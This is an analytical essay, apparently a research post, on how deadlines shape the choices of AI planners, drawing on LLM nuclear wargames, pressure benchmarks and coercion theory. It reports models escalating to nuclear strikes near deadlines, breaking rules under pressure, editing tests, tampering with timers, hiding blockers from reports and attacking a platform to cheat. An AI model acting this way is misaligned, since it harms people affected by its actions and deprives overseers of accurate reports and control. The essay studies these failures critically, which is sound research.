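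Neither side set the other an announced deadline, but both knew about the finite horizon.

| Model | Wins and losses, open-ended | Wins and losses, deadline | Mean action level, open-ended | Mean action level, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

The win and loss counts exclude the three games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 changed far more under deadlines than the other models did. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which lies between threatening the opponent's cities and preparing to destroy them. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game.

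The mean action levels of Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed under a deadline, as both already played violently without one. GPT-5.2 rose to about their level. Payne suggests that training on human ratings of its answers taught GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which held until defeat looked certain. That would explain why only GPT-5.2 changed, but Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it.

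### What happened near the deadlines

The clearest case of late escalation came in a scenario about rare-earth mining rights. Whichever side controlled more territory on turn 15 would win the whole concession. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude Sonnet 4 on that turn. Claude forecast another conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had consistently chosen that option. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning, "We are currently behind, and there is no future turn to recover." It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but the alternative as "certain strategic defeat," which is the comparison a planner using backward induction would make on a last turn. It then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

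GPT-5.2 made similar jumps in two other games. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points, about one point short of a knockout. GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities (850) and won. On turn 19 of a 20-turn game against Gemini, in a scenario called Regime Survival, GPT-5.2 went from a conventional attack (80) on the previous turn to a series of tactical nuclear strikes (725). It described the strikes as "strictly limited to military targets," but an accident turned them into strategic nuclear war, which ended the game.

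Strategic nuclear war happened three times in the tournament, always in a game with a deadline. Payne writes that all three cases occurred at "an approaching deadline," but judging by the turn numbers, only the one on turn 19 did. The other two came on turns 4 and 5 of games that could have lasted 15 turns. Both games used a scenario called First Strike, in which planners were told that the opponent might launch within hours and that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. A planner that took this literally would have had good reason to strike at once, whatever the turn limit.

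Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war on turn 4, but GPT-5.2 never did. On turn 5 of the other First Strike game, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950), and an accident escalated this to strategic nuclear war. An accident had the same result in Regime Survival. GPT-5.2 is still partly responsible, because accidents could happen only to a side that had chosen a nuclear-level action. A planner that takes bigger risks near its deadline also makes accidents more likely at that point.

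Six of the twelve deadline games ended within two turns of the limit. Some bunching there is inevitable, since any game still going at the deadline has to stop. But by Payne's count, eleven of the twelve games ended in a knockout, so at least five of those six ended with a decisive move, not because time ran out.

The open-ended games also had a last turn, because the models knew play was capped at 40 turns. Only two games lasted that long. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 announced on turn 40 that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175), then threatened GPT-5.2's cities (850), explaining that its position was "catastrophic." This looks like late escalation in a supposedly open-ended game, so the tournament is better understood as comparing a near deadline with a distant one.

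### How much of this was the deadline?

No scenario was run both with and without a deadline, which is the biggest problem with the comparison. The open-ended games were about a test of an alliance and the rise of a new power. Among the deadline scenarios, the mining contest was winner-take-all and First Strike involved a threat of annihilation. In Regime Survival, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and the prompt included the line "all options must be considered." GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these stakes more than to the deadline. Payne concedes in a footnote that the design cannot fully separate the two.

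The deadline scenarios were sometimes also clearer about how to win. The open-ended prompts focused on credibility and decline, while the mining prompt gave the exact rule for winning and the turn on which it would apply. In its reasoning on turn 19 of Regime Survival, GPT-5.2 called territory "the only victory metric." When a model escalates after being told exactly how to win, the rule may have contributed as much as the deadline.

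That rule ignored destruction, so a leader with ruined cities and slightly more territory would win unless both sides chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn, which ended the game in mutual destruction. Nuclear strikes also wore down both sides' forces, but on the last turn this didn't affect the result because there was no more fighting to come. Late escalation was therefore often the right move under the rules, and the tournament is weak evidence of what the models would do if the objective also took deaths into account.

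Under the rules, the models also had little reason to compromise. They could choose from eight concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to surrender, but chose none in 21 games. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, of which only 27 percent led the opponent to de-escalate on the next turn.

Some of the numbers are also weaker evidence than they seem. The scores for violent actions are much further apart than those for mild ones, so a single nuclear turn can raise the mean a lot, especially in a short game. Suppose a model chose 80 on every turn except one, when it chose 850. Its mean would be 150 over 11 turns but 115 over 22, which are roughly the average lengths of the deadline and open-ended games. Part of GPT-5.2's rise from 78 to 200 could come from this effect of game length. The rise in its peaks is better evidence, because a shorter game gives a model fewer chances to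 reach a high one.

Something about the deadline games almost certainly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, although the sample of 21 games cannot show what. Excluding its game against itself, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of four open-ended games and in all eight deadline games. If the two kinds of game were alike, a split that lopsided would happen only about 2 percent of the time. The mix of opponents doesn't explain the change in results either. GPT-5.2 played Claude three times in each condition, losing all three open-ended games and winning all three with a deadline.

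The best evidence that the deadline itself affected escalation comes from earlier runs that Payne mentions only briefly. GPT-5.2 held back in the First Strike scenario when no deadline was enforced, even though it was still told in the prompt that survival depended on striking first. In an earlier version of the mining contest, it was still trying on turn 40 to win back territory "while avoiding a spiral into actual nuclear employment." These runs suggest that frightening stakes alone were not enough to make GPT-5.2 escalate, but Payne gives no totals for them, so it is hard to know how typical they were.

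### Escalation without a deadline

Some nuclear wargames between language models turn out less violently. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Nuclear strikes began only after Red was given an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

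Red's new objective was compellent because it required Blue to give something up, and League and Dawson mention no deadline. An explicit compellent goal may therefore be enough to produce escalation without a deadline. If so, some of the apparent effect of deadlines in Payne's tournament could come from the clearer goals in the deadline scenarios. Clearer goals can't explain all the escalation, however, because Claude and Gemini also escalated readily in Payne's open-ended games.

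League and Dawson make modest claims about their result. They ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both its goals and its style of moves. They also point out that more runs of the same model would not reveal its biases, because the same biases would affect every run.

Researchers noticed another possible source of error in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened in the game. The model seemed to be repeating history instead of responding to its situation. A nuclear strike on the last turn could similarly be copied from fiction, where crises tend to peak just as time runs out.

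The belief that language models are prone to escalate comes from research on older systems, including two 2024 studies that Payne cites. Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

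### One decision in the last round

Newer models have also faced a last-round nuclear decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country called Alpha in the tenth and final round of a contest over a resource. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, so every model had the same history. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and launching them would eliminate its rival, Beta, and win the game immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. In the prompt, Touchent presented the scenario as an academic game, never mentioned civilians, and told the model that its leadership expected it to win.

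The table shows how often each of six models launched, as a percentage of 30 runs with English prompts per entry. In the "losing" version, Alpha controlled 10 percent of the resource and Beta 55 percent. In the "winning" version these shares were reversed, and in the "even" version each side had 30 percent.

| Model | Losing | Even | Winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97 | 93 | 40 |
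| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 33 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100 | 100 | 53 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 93 | 88 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Claude Opus 4.6's behavior mostly fit the theory of late escalation. It usually launched when Alpha was about to lose and had no other way to win, and never launched otherwise. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when Alpha was going to win without launching, so desperation can't explain its behavior. Models from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek launched in at least 83 percent of runs in every version of the test.

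These results cannot show whether being in the last round made a difference, because Touchent did not ask for the same decision in an earlier round. The rules would have favoured a launch there too, since a planner whose only goal is to win has no reason to delay a strike that is certain to work and carries no penalty. The lack of any penalty may also explain why GPT-5.2 launched so readily here after stopping short of the top option in Payne's games, where the other side could hit back.

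Touchent was mainly interested in the effect of language. With Japanese prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6's launch rate in the even version fell from 93 percent to 17 percent. In the winning version, adding an instruction to reason in English to a prompt already in English raised its rate from 40 percent to 93 percent. The payoffs and the deadline were the same throughout. If one added sentence can change the launch rate that much, it is risky to attribute a difference between two scenarios to a deadline when almost all of their wording also differs.

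### Deadlines in negotiations and office work

Experiments on business tasks can be better controlled, because researchers can change what an agent knows about the time and keep everything else the same. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) did this with pairs of agents negotiating a job offer. The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up the time it would take to say aloud. In one condition, the agents learned the limit only at the start. In the other, they also saw the seconds left at every turn.

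Pairs of agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when they knew only the time limit, and in 32 percent when they could also see the time left. Their offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the odds that an agent would accept one were more than six times as high with the countdown. When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the time limit with a limit of five to nine turns, 98 to 100 percent of negotiations ended in a deal. The agents could evidently negotiate, but they were bad at judging how much time had passed.

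A planner may therefore fail to act on a deadline plainly written in its instructions if it doesn't track how much time is left. Payne's games had numbered turns, which language models seem to handle much better than seconds. A planner working in real time without a clock might miss its deadline, and adding a clock could make it more effective but also more likely to escalate near the end.

The countdown also made the agents more willing to settle, which is the opposite of what happened in the nuclear games. Time pressure seems to push an agent toward whatever its objective still rewards, and the results probably differed because the two tests rewarded agreement differently. Many job offers would have suited both negotiators, so accepting a mediocre one in the last few seconds was better than running out of time. In Payne's games, one side's gain was always the other's loss, and a compromise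 that left a model slightly behind was no better for it than a heavy defeat.

Other experiments have tested whether pressure makes agents break rules. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models nearly a thousand tasks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Each task came with a safe tool and a harmful one that could also complete it. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returned an error, so a model could finish the task only by breaking the rules.

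A model that kept to the rules then received up to twelve messages, each applying more pressure than the last. The messages used six kinds of pressure, including time, money and threats to the model's survival. On average, models used the harmful tool in 18.6 percent of tasks before any pressure and in 46.9 percent by the end. Results varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 went from 2.2 percent to 10.5 percent, and Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 3.7 percent to 77.8 percent. When asked directly, the models identified the harmful tool as prohibited more than 99 percent of the time.

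Time pressure produced an average of 46.4 percent, in the middle of a narrow range from 42.8 percent for offers of power to 49.0 percent for financial pressure. A deadline was apparently no worse than other kinds of pressure. The 46.4 percent also reflects other changes in the messages. As the date in them drew closer, from more than six months away to less than an hour, the messages described worse consequences, demanded more urgency, offered more resources, announced closer monitoring and came from increasingly senior people.

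The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 percent also overstates the effect of pressure in general. A run without pressure allowed up to 12 exchanges with the model, while a full run with pressure allowed up to 156, during which the safe tool kept failing. Some models might have given in after that many failures even without pressure. Sehwag and colleagues did not include a long run without pressure, which would have separated the effect of pressure from the effect of repeated failure.

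The timing of the violations doesn't look much like late escalation either. About 13 percent of the runs still going ended in a violation after the first message, and only about 1 percent after the twelfth, according to calculations from published figures that combine all six kinds of pressure. The rate fell partly because a model that had already resisted eleven messages was likely to resist another. But under time pressure, the first message put the deadline more than six months away, so many models gave in long before time was short.

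Agents can also break rules without any deadline. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, found that agents planning trips satisfied fewer of their constraints when the task ran to more than fifty steps or when their tools became unreliable. Other tests put a rule in direct conflict with a goal. One task forbade flying but set a deadline that the agent could meet only by air. The right response was to refuse, but Jiang and Tang report that agents under this pressure tended to break the rule and then justify it, and that compliance fell faster in models with stronger reasoning. They distinguish this from specification gaming because the rules were well written and the agents understood them.

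In *BazaarBench* (2026), language-model agents bought and sold goods among themselves, and deadline pressure increased both deals and seller failures. The tested agents agreed to 1,921 deals under pressure, compared with 1,457 without it. The share of completed purchases linked to a failure by the seller rose from 14 percent to 19 percent, so the extra failures were not just a result of the extra trade. Under pressure, 161 of the 170 purchases linked to a seller failure involved an item that the seller had also promised to someone else.

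The agents under deadline pressure in *BazaarBench* also had explicit sales and purchase targets, which the other agents did not. As in the nuclear games, the agents with a deadline also had a clearer goal. The effect also depended on the market. The share of purchases linked to failures rose by about ten percentage points in two of the three simulated markets but did not rise in the third, where the other traders ran on GPT-5.5.

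### Changing only the date

Neither Payne nor Touchent ran the same crisis with two different deadlines, which would isolate the effect of the date. Such an experiment could use the mining contest, for example, with one fixed version of one model. The prompts would differ only in the turn when the permits expire, with some games ending on turn 10 and others on turn 20. The opponent should follow a script, because a second model would also know the deadline and might change its behaviour. Accidents should be switched off.

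The possible explanations for escalation predict different results. The turn numbers below are only illustrative.

| Cause of the escalation | Deadline on turn 10 | Deadline on turn 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Little time is left | Turns 9–10 | Turns 19–20 |
| Milder pressure has repeatedly failed | About turn 7 | About turn 7 |
| The scenario is frightening | Turns 1–3 | Turns 1–3 |

League and Dawson have proposed a related experiment, with one model and one scenario, to test whether escalation comes from explicit goals or from choosing moves off a menu. They estimate it would take a few hundred runs. Varying the deadline in the same experiment would show whether a compellent goal and a deadline each cause escalation on their own or only together.

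The number of runs matters because the real effect may be smaller than the one Payne found. If a nearer deadline raised the rate of nuclear use from 30 percent to 50 percent, researchers would need about 90 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the change. Payne had twelve of one kind and nine of the other. Those games are still worth a closer look. Payne has put the full results online, so anyone can check whether the violence in each game rose with the number of turns played or with the number remaining.

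Touchent's method suggests a simpler test with one decision per run. Each prompt would describe the same nine rounds and then state either that round 10 is the last or that ten more rounds will follow. Launching would need to carry some penalty, or the model would have no reason to wait in either version. With 30 runs of each version, an effect as large as the one in Payne's tournament would be easy to see.

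## How could a planner meet its deadline without getting what was wanted?

A planner with few turns left can escalate, or it can settle for less if its objective counts the result as a success. Premature success means recording an aim as achieved when the change is partial, temporary or only apparent. This may be an honest mistake, since a garrison that withdraws across the border on 31 May looks the same that day whether or not it plans to return. It is specification gaming when the planner scores well because the written objective gives temporary and permanent withdrawals the same credit.

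### Four routes

A planner told to get a garrison out of a province by 1 June could accept temporary or cosmetic compliance. The garrison might leave on 31 May and return on 5 June, or its soldiers might stay where they are in police uniforms. The planner would get full credit at the deadline and the garrison would keep the province, so neither would have a reason to draw attention to the arrangement, even though the government that wanted the soldiers gone would lose out.

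Symbolic compliance sometimes achieves the aim. Schelling accepts in *The Art of Commitment* that "verbal compliance may be enough" if the aim is itself some statement of surrender. For example, a government that wants an apology gets what it wanted when it receives one.

A planner can also shrink the demand to fit the time left. Suppose the garrison has 4,000 soldiers and needs 20 days to leave, but only five days remain. About 1,000 soldiers could be gone by the deadline, and a planner that reads "get the garrison to withdraw" as "get some of the garrison to withdraw" can still record a success. Vague demands make this easier. Schelling observes that "Go back" leads to "How far?", and that coercers are tempted to change their aims once a campaign has started. Governments also reduce their demands, often sensibly, but a minister who does so has to defend the decision, whereas a planner that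 reinterprets its instructions may make the same change without telling anyone.

The planner could also report accurate figures but choose a favourable measure, or a favourable moment to measure. Suppose the number of soldiers in the province varies with leave and exercises, and on any given day has a 10 percent chance of falling below the level that counts as a withdrawal. A count on a date fixed in advance would show success 10 percent of the time. If the planner can pick any one of thirty daily counts, and the days are independent, it will find at least one low enough 96 percent of the time. If the tanks have left but the infantry has stayed, it could count only tanks.

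Finally, a planner with access to the system that scores it can alter the clock or the record. It might backdate a withdrawal, log the garrison as departed when nobody has moved, or change its stored deadline from 1 June to 1 July. The extra month would remove its reason to strike on 31 May, but the people who set the deadline would no longer control how long the campaign lasts.

### A deal that gets signed and a deal that lasts

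Suppose the planner has time to pursue only one of two deals. The cosmetic deal requires a token withdrawal by the garrison. It has an 80 percent chance of being signed by the deadline and, if signed, a 20 percent chance of lasting. The durable deal requires the garrison to hand its bases to inspectors. It has a 40 percent chance of being signed in time and, if signed, a 90 percent chance of lasting.

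| Outcome | Cosmetic deal | Durable deal |
|---|---|---|
| No deal by the deadline | 20% | 60% |
| Signed, then collapses | 64% | 4% |
| Signed and lasts | 16% | 36% |

If the objective is scored at the deadline, the cosmetic deal scores 0.80 and the durable one 0.40, so the planner pursues the cosmetic deal. If only lasting compliance counts, the durable deal scores higher, 0.36 to 0.16. The planner can pursue the cosmetic deal without deceiving anyone or misjudging anything, even knowing that the deal will probably collapse.

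Splitting the credit between signing and lasting compliance may not be enough to make the planner choose the durable deal. If a share *w* of the credit is for the signature and the rest is for lasting compliance, the cosmetic deal is worth 0.16 + 0.64*w* and the durable deal 0.36 + 0.04*w*, so the durable deal scores higher only when *w* is below one third. With an even split, the cosmetic deal still wins by 0.48 to 0.38.

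### Scoring over a period

An objective could instead count the days of compliance after the deadline. Suppose that any deal that is going to collapse does so after 30 days. Over a window of *L* days, where *L* is at least 30, the expected days of compliance are:

- Cosmetic deal: 0.8 × (0.2*L* + 0.8 × 30) = 0.16*L* + 19.2
- Durable deal: 0.4 × (0.9*L* + 0.1 × 30) = 0.36*L* + 1.2

| Window after the deadline | Cosmetic deal | Durable deal |
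|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 24.0 | 12.0 |
| 60 days | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| 90 days | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 180 days | 48.0 | 66.0 |

A 60-day window is long enough to reveal every collapse, but it still favours the cosmetic deal because the planner gets credit for the 30 good days before the collapse. In this example, the window has to be more than three times as long as a bad deal takes to fail to stop favouring that deal.

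A stricter rule would give credit only if compliance held throughout the window. The window could then be barely longer than 30 days. But one brief violation would count the same as a garrison that never left, and after that the planner would have nothing to gain by repairing the deal.

If the aim is sustained good behaviour, some delay is unavoidable, because, as Schelling points out, a target cannot deliver it on the timetable of a crisis. The coercer has to keep forces ready throughout that period, or a garrison that has withdrawn will have little to fear from coming back. The planner's operators wait months to learn whether it chose well, and by then an election or a bad harvest may have affected the result. A simulation can run through those months quickly, but it has to represent the aftermath of a withdrawal realistically, which is harder than representing whether somebody signs an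 agreement.

Changing the planner's choice also has a drawback, because pursuing the durable deal triples the chance of having no deal on 1 June. And a 180-day window only moves the finite horizon to 28 November, so the planner's score is unaffected if the garrison returns on the 29th.

The operators could avoid the wait by estimating, at the deadline, how likely the deal is to last, and using that estimate as the terminal value. A signed cosmetic deal would earn 20 points and a signed durable deal 90. The expected scores are then 16 and 36, so the planner correctly chooses the durable deal without delay. However, it now gains by making a weak deal look strong. If it can raise the estimate for the cosmetic deal above 45 percent, that deal again has the higher expected score.

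### Kosovo, October 1998

In 1998, Yugoslav and Serbian forces were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army, an ethnic Albanian insurgent group, in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. The fighting drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. On 13 October, NATO authorised air strikes to begin in four days unless the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, met international demands to pull back his forces. Milošević had just reached an agreement with the American envoy Richard Holbrooke, and NATO extended the deadline to 27 October. By then more than 4,000 special police had left Kosovo, and NATO judged this sufficient and held off the strikes.

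The withdrawal did not last. The insurgents, who had not signed the agreement, moved into positions the police had left. Government forces were on the offensive again by late December, and in January they killed 45 Albanians in the village of Račak. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 and continued for 78 days.

Scoring the objective on 27 October would have recorded a success, and scoring it a month later probably would have too, since the larger offensives had not begun. Scoring it at the end of January would have recorded a failure. The result depended on the length of the window, as in the worked example, and also on the choice of measure. Counting the police who left did not show who took over their positions, and the insurgents' return gave Belgrade a reason, or at least a pretext, to send its forces back.

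As precautions, NATO kept its authorisation for air strikes in force so it could repeat the threat, and the agreement provided for up to 2,000 unarmed international observers. Schelling's advice for securing sustained compliance includes using a threat that the coercer can repeat, but here that was not enough. The October agreement still let many displaced people find shelter before winter.

### What AI systems have done

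No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI planner would accept a hollow withdrawal. Related evidence comes mostly from programming, where a task often counts as finished when the code passes automated tests. The agent can often read those tests and sometimes change them.

An early example comes from the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to write code, run experiments and draft papers. Its developers had limited how long each experiment could run. When some experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The developers said this happened in some cases, without giving a rate, and recommended running the system in a restricted environment.

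Later models interfered with timing more elaborately. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, by OpenAI's o3. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program looked up the correct answer that the scoring system had already calculated. It also switched off the step that let the scorer measure the real running time, so the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

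o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs across one broad set of METR's tasks, but in every run of one task in another set. METR suggests that seeing the full scoring code in the second set may have made cheating both easier and more likely to occur to the model. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the graphics program followed the user's intention, it answered no ten times out of ten. Human testers very rarely cheated in the same way, although they did sometimes fail to start their clocks on time.

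Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating by making honest success impossible. They took ordinary programming tasks and changed the tests to contradict the written descriptions. A description might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agents were told to follow the description over the tests, so any agent that passed must have cheated. On tasks that involved repairing large programs, GPT-5 passed 76 percent when the researchers had changed a single expected answer, and 54 percent when they had added a test that contradicted an existing one.

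Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. Another method was to count the test's calls to a function and change the answer on a later call.

The remedies worked unevenly. The last two rows of the table use rates from METR's tests, with 20 runs per prompt. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces these rates.

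| Tested by | Model and task | Remedy | Cheating without it | Cheating with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, short programs | Strict instructions to stop and explain faulty tests | 92% | 1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, repairs to large programs | Similar strict instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, repairs to large programs | Option to end the task and flag it for a human | 54% | 9% |
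| Zhong and colleagues | o3, repairs to large programs | Option to end the task and flag it for a human | 49% | 12% |
| METR | o3, optimising a program | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
| METR | o3, optimising a program | Request to use only the methods the designer likely intended | 80% | 95% |

Telling a model not to cheat had little effect in METR's task. Strict instructions nearly eliminated cheating on short programs but hardly helped on large ones. Giving the agent a way to stop worked much better for the OpenAI models but had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero but also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only kept the agents from editing them, but the agents could still write code that detected them.

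The table doesn't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because agents could pass Zhong and colleagues' tasks only by cheating, and METR's rates come from a single task on which o3 usually cheated. Rogero cites an analysis of real coding sessions, nearly 2 percent of which contained flagrant or highly consequential cases of agents overstating their success or weakening checks on their work. Rogero also finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often, although their cheating has become more sophisticated.

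An agent can also mislead by leaving something out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception," in which a model hits an obstacle, such as a missing file, and doesn't mention it when reporting on its work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, relays a report that Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that hiding them is still rare. Owen advises users to run the tests themselves rather than rely on the agent's summary.

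### From software to coercion

Several parts of the argument are based on observed behaviour. AI agents have interfered with clocks, rewritten the tests used to evaluate them and left known obstacles out of their reports. Some did so despite instructions not to, and o3 could recognise that its plan was not what the user wanted.

A visible countdown made the negotiators in Sehgal and colleagues' study more willing to settle, and the traders in *BazaarBench* made more deals under deadline pressure but broke more of them. The traders' behaviour is fairly close to preferring to get a deal signed over getting one that will hold, although the deadline was not the only thing that had changed for them. Payne's nuclear games provide no evidence on this, because no model ever had any concession to accept.

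The claims that a planner would accept a cosmetic withdrawal from an adversary, or quietly reduce a political demand, are inferences. The first follows if the planner maximises a score fixed at the deadline, but a language model given a written instruction may not behave like that. It might ask what the government wants the withdrawal for.

The role of the deadline is also inferred. The agents in *ImpossibleBench* cheated on tasks that more time would not have made possible. A demand that the garrison cannot meet in the five days left is similarly impossible, but nobody has shown that running out of time has the same effect as a contradictory test. Repeated failure did have a modest effect. When Zhong and colleagues allowed several submissions, with feedback on the failures, the average cheating rate rose from 33 percent to 38 percent.

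It is even harder to say whether tampering would succeed. A coding agent often works in the same folder as its tests, whereas satellites, inspectors and journalists can count soldiers without the planner's help. Independent counts would make it difficult to invent a withdrawal, but they wouldn't stop the planner from quoting the most favorable count. Separate ownership doesn't fully protect a record either. Rogero describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on the tests they had been given.

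A false report of a withdrawal could also go undetected longer than a false report about a program. Anyone can rerun a program's tests in minutes, but it may take months to learn whether a garrison has left for good. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports one researcher's impression that AI systems oversell their work more often on tasks that are very difficult or hard to check. In *ImpossibleBench*, automated monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short programs but only 42 to 65 percent on large ones.

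### Is an early declaration the safer failure?

If the alternative on 31 May is a last-minute bombing strike, many people would prefer that the planner accept a hollow withdrawal, and they might not want to train it out of doing so.

The two deals show when that preference is right. Suppose missing the deadline always leads to violence, and a share *r* of collapsed deals leads to violence later. The total chance of violence is then 0.2 + 0.64*r* with the cosmetic deal and 0.6 + 0.04*r* with the durable one. These are equal when *r* is two thirds. If half of collapsed deals end in violence, the cosmetic deal is safer, with a 52 percent chance of violence compared with 62 percent for the durable deal. If all of them do, the cosmetic deal is more dangerous, with an 84 percent chance compared with 64 percent.

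This calculation treats violence after a collapse as no worse than violence at the deadline. If later violence were twice as bad, the cosmetic deal would be safer only when fewer than a third of collapses led to violence. Later violence might be worse because the garrison could use the extra time to dig in, as the Soviets could have used a delay to get their missiles in Cuba working. On the other hand, a few quiet months may let civilians leave or give the two sides time to reach a political settlement.

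The reply also assumes that the planner stops applying force once it has recorded a success, and that nobody is harmed by believing the record. Refugees might go home because the log lists the garrison as gone. The government might end a blockade that it could not easily restore. The planner could avoid these harms by stopping its campaign and instead reporting that 3,000 of the 4,000 soldiers are still there. The government could then decide whether to accept that, ask for more or give the garrison longer. But if the objective scores that report the same as no withdrawal at all, the planner does better by recording the departure of 1,000 soldiers as a success.

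## How does the target respond to a deadline it knows about?

The examples so far represent the garrison mostly as a set of probabilities, but a real target has leaders who read the threat, guess what will follow and choose a response. They can concede at the last moment, wait out the deadline, attack first, or offer just enough to make the threat awkward to carry out.

Suppose, as before, that the occupier loses 10 by leaving the province and 50 by being bombed. It loses 3 by making a token withdrawal and 35 by attacking first, since that starts a war but destroys some of the bombers on the ground. Its best choice depends on how likely it thinks a strike is after each response.

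| Chance of a strike if it stays / makes a token withdrawal / leaves | Loss from staying | Loss from a token withdrawal | Loss from leaving | Loss from attacking first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 90% / 0% | 45 | 48 | 10 | 35 | Leave |
| 10% / 10% / 0% | 5 | 8 | 10 | 35 | Stay |
| 60% / 10% / 0% | 30 | 8 | 10 | 35 | Token withdrawal |
| 90% / 90% / 60% | 45 | 48 | 40 | 35 | Attack first |

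Leaving is better for the occupier than staying only if it lowers the chance of a strike by more than 20 percentage points. So the threat can fail even when the occupier is sure the planner means it, because the occupier may expect to be bombed whether it leaves or stays. Schelling makes the same point about a man with a gun. His threat, "one more step and I shoot," works only if he also implies that he won't shoot someone who stops.

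The token withdrawal in the third row works because human governments find it hard to justify bombing an army that has started to go home. An AI planner whose objective gives credit only for a complete withdrawal does not have this difficulty, so a target that expects it to hesitate like a human government could make a token withdrawal and still be bombed.

### Whose time runs out first?

In 1999, Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan worked out what perfectly rational agents would do if they bargained against deadlines. Their model makes these assumptions:

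- Two agents are dividing a gain whose size both know, so more for one means less for the other.
- Each agent has a firm deadline, after which it can no longer benefit from a deal.
- Neither knows the other's deadline, but both know how likely each possible date is.
- Either agent can make or accept an offer at any moment.

In *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings summarise the result that both agents wait until the earlier of their two deadlines, when the agent with that deadline concedes everything.

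An agent that reaches its deadline without a deal gets nothing, so at that point it has no reason to refuse even terrible terms. Each agent therefore wants to outlast the other. If one offers an equal split, the offer suggests that its deadline is near, because an agent that expected to last longer would not give half away. The other agent should then refuse and wait. Both can foresee this, so neither makes the offer. In most cases this holds regardless of how impatient or cautious the agents are.

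In Fatima and colleagues' version, each agent privately believes that the other has one of two possible deadlines and one of two possible price limits. The agent with the later deadline still takes the whole gain, but impatience now affects the result.

This puts a planner with an internal deadline at a disadvantage, because a withdrawal after that date earns it nothing, whereas the occupier can benefit from holding the province indefinitely. In Sandholm and Vulkan's terms, the planner has the earlier deadline and should give way. The occupier is in an even better position than the agents in their model, since it keeps the province if there is no deal.

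An ultimatum is meant to reverse these positions by adding a punishment, which the model leaves out. This works only if the planner would carry out the punishment. The planner in the earlier worked example would strike on the last turn, and an occupier who had read its objective would expect that. If the penalty for striking were high enough to rule out strikes, the same occupier could safely let the deadline pass.

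### Concessions at the eleventh hour

People are less ruthless than the agents in these models and often agree to split a gain equally, but they do tend to wait until the deadline is near. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) called this the deadline effect. Agreements in their laboratory experiments bunched near the end of the time allowed, and this pattern varied far less than other features of the outcome when the terms of the bargaining changed. Williams (1983) found a similar pattern in one sample of lawsuits, where 70 percent of the cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 percent on the day of the trial.

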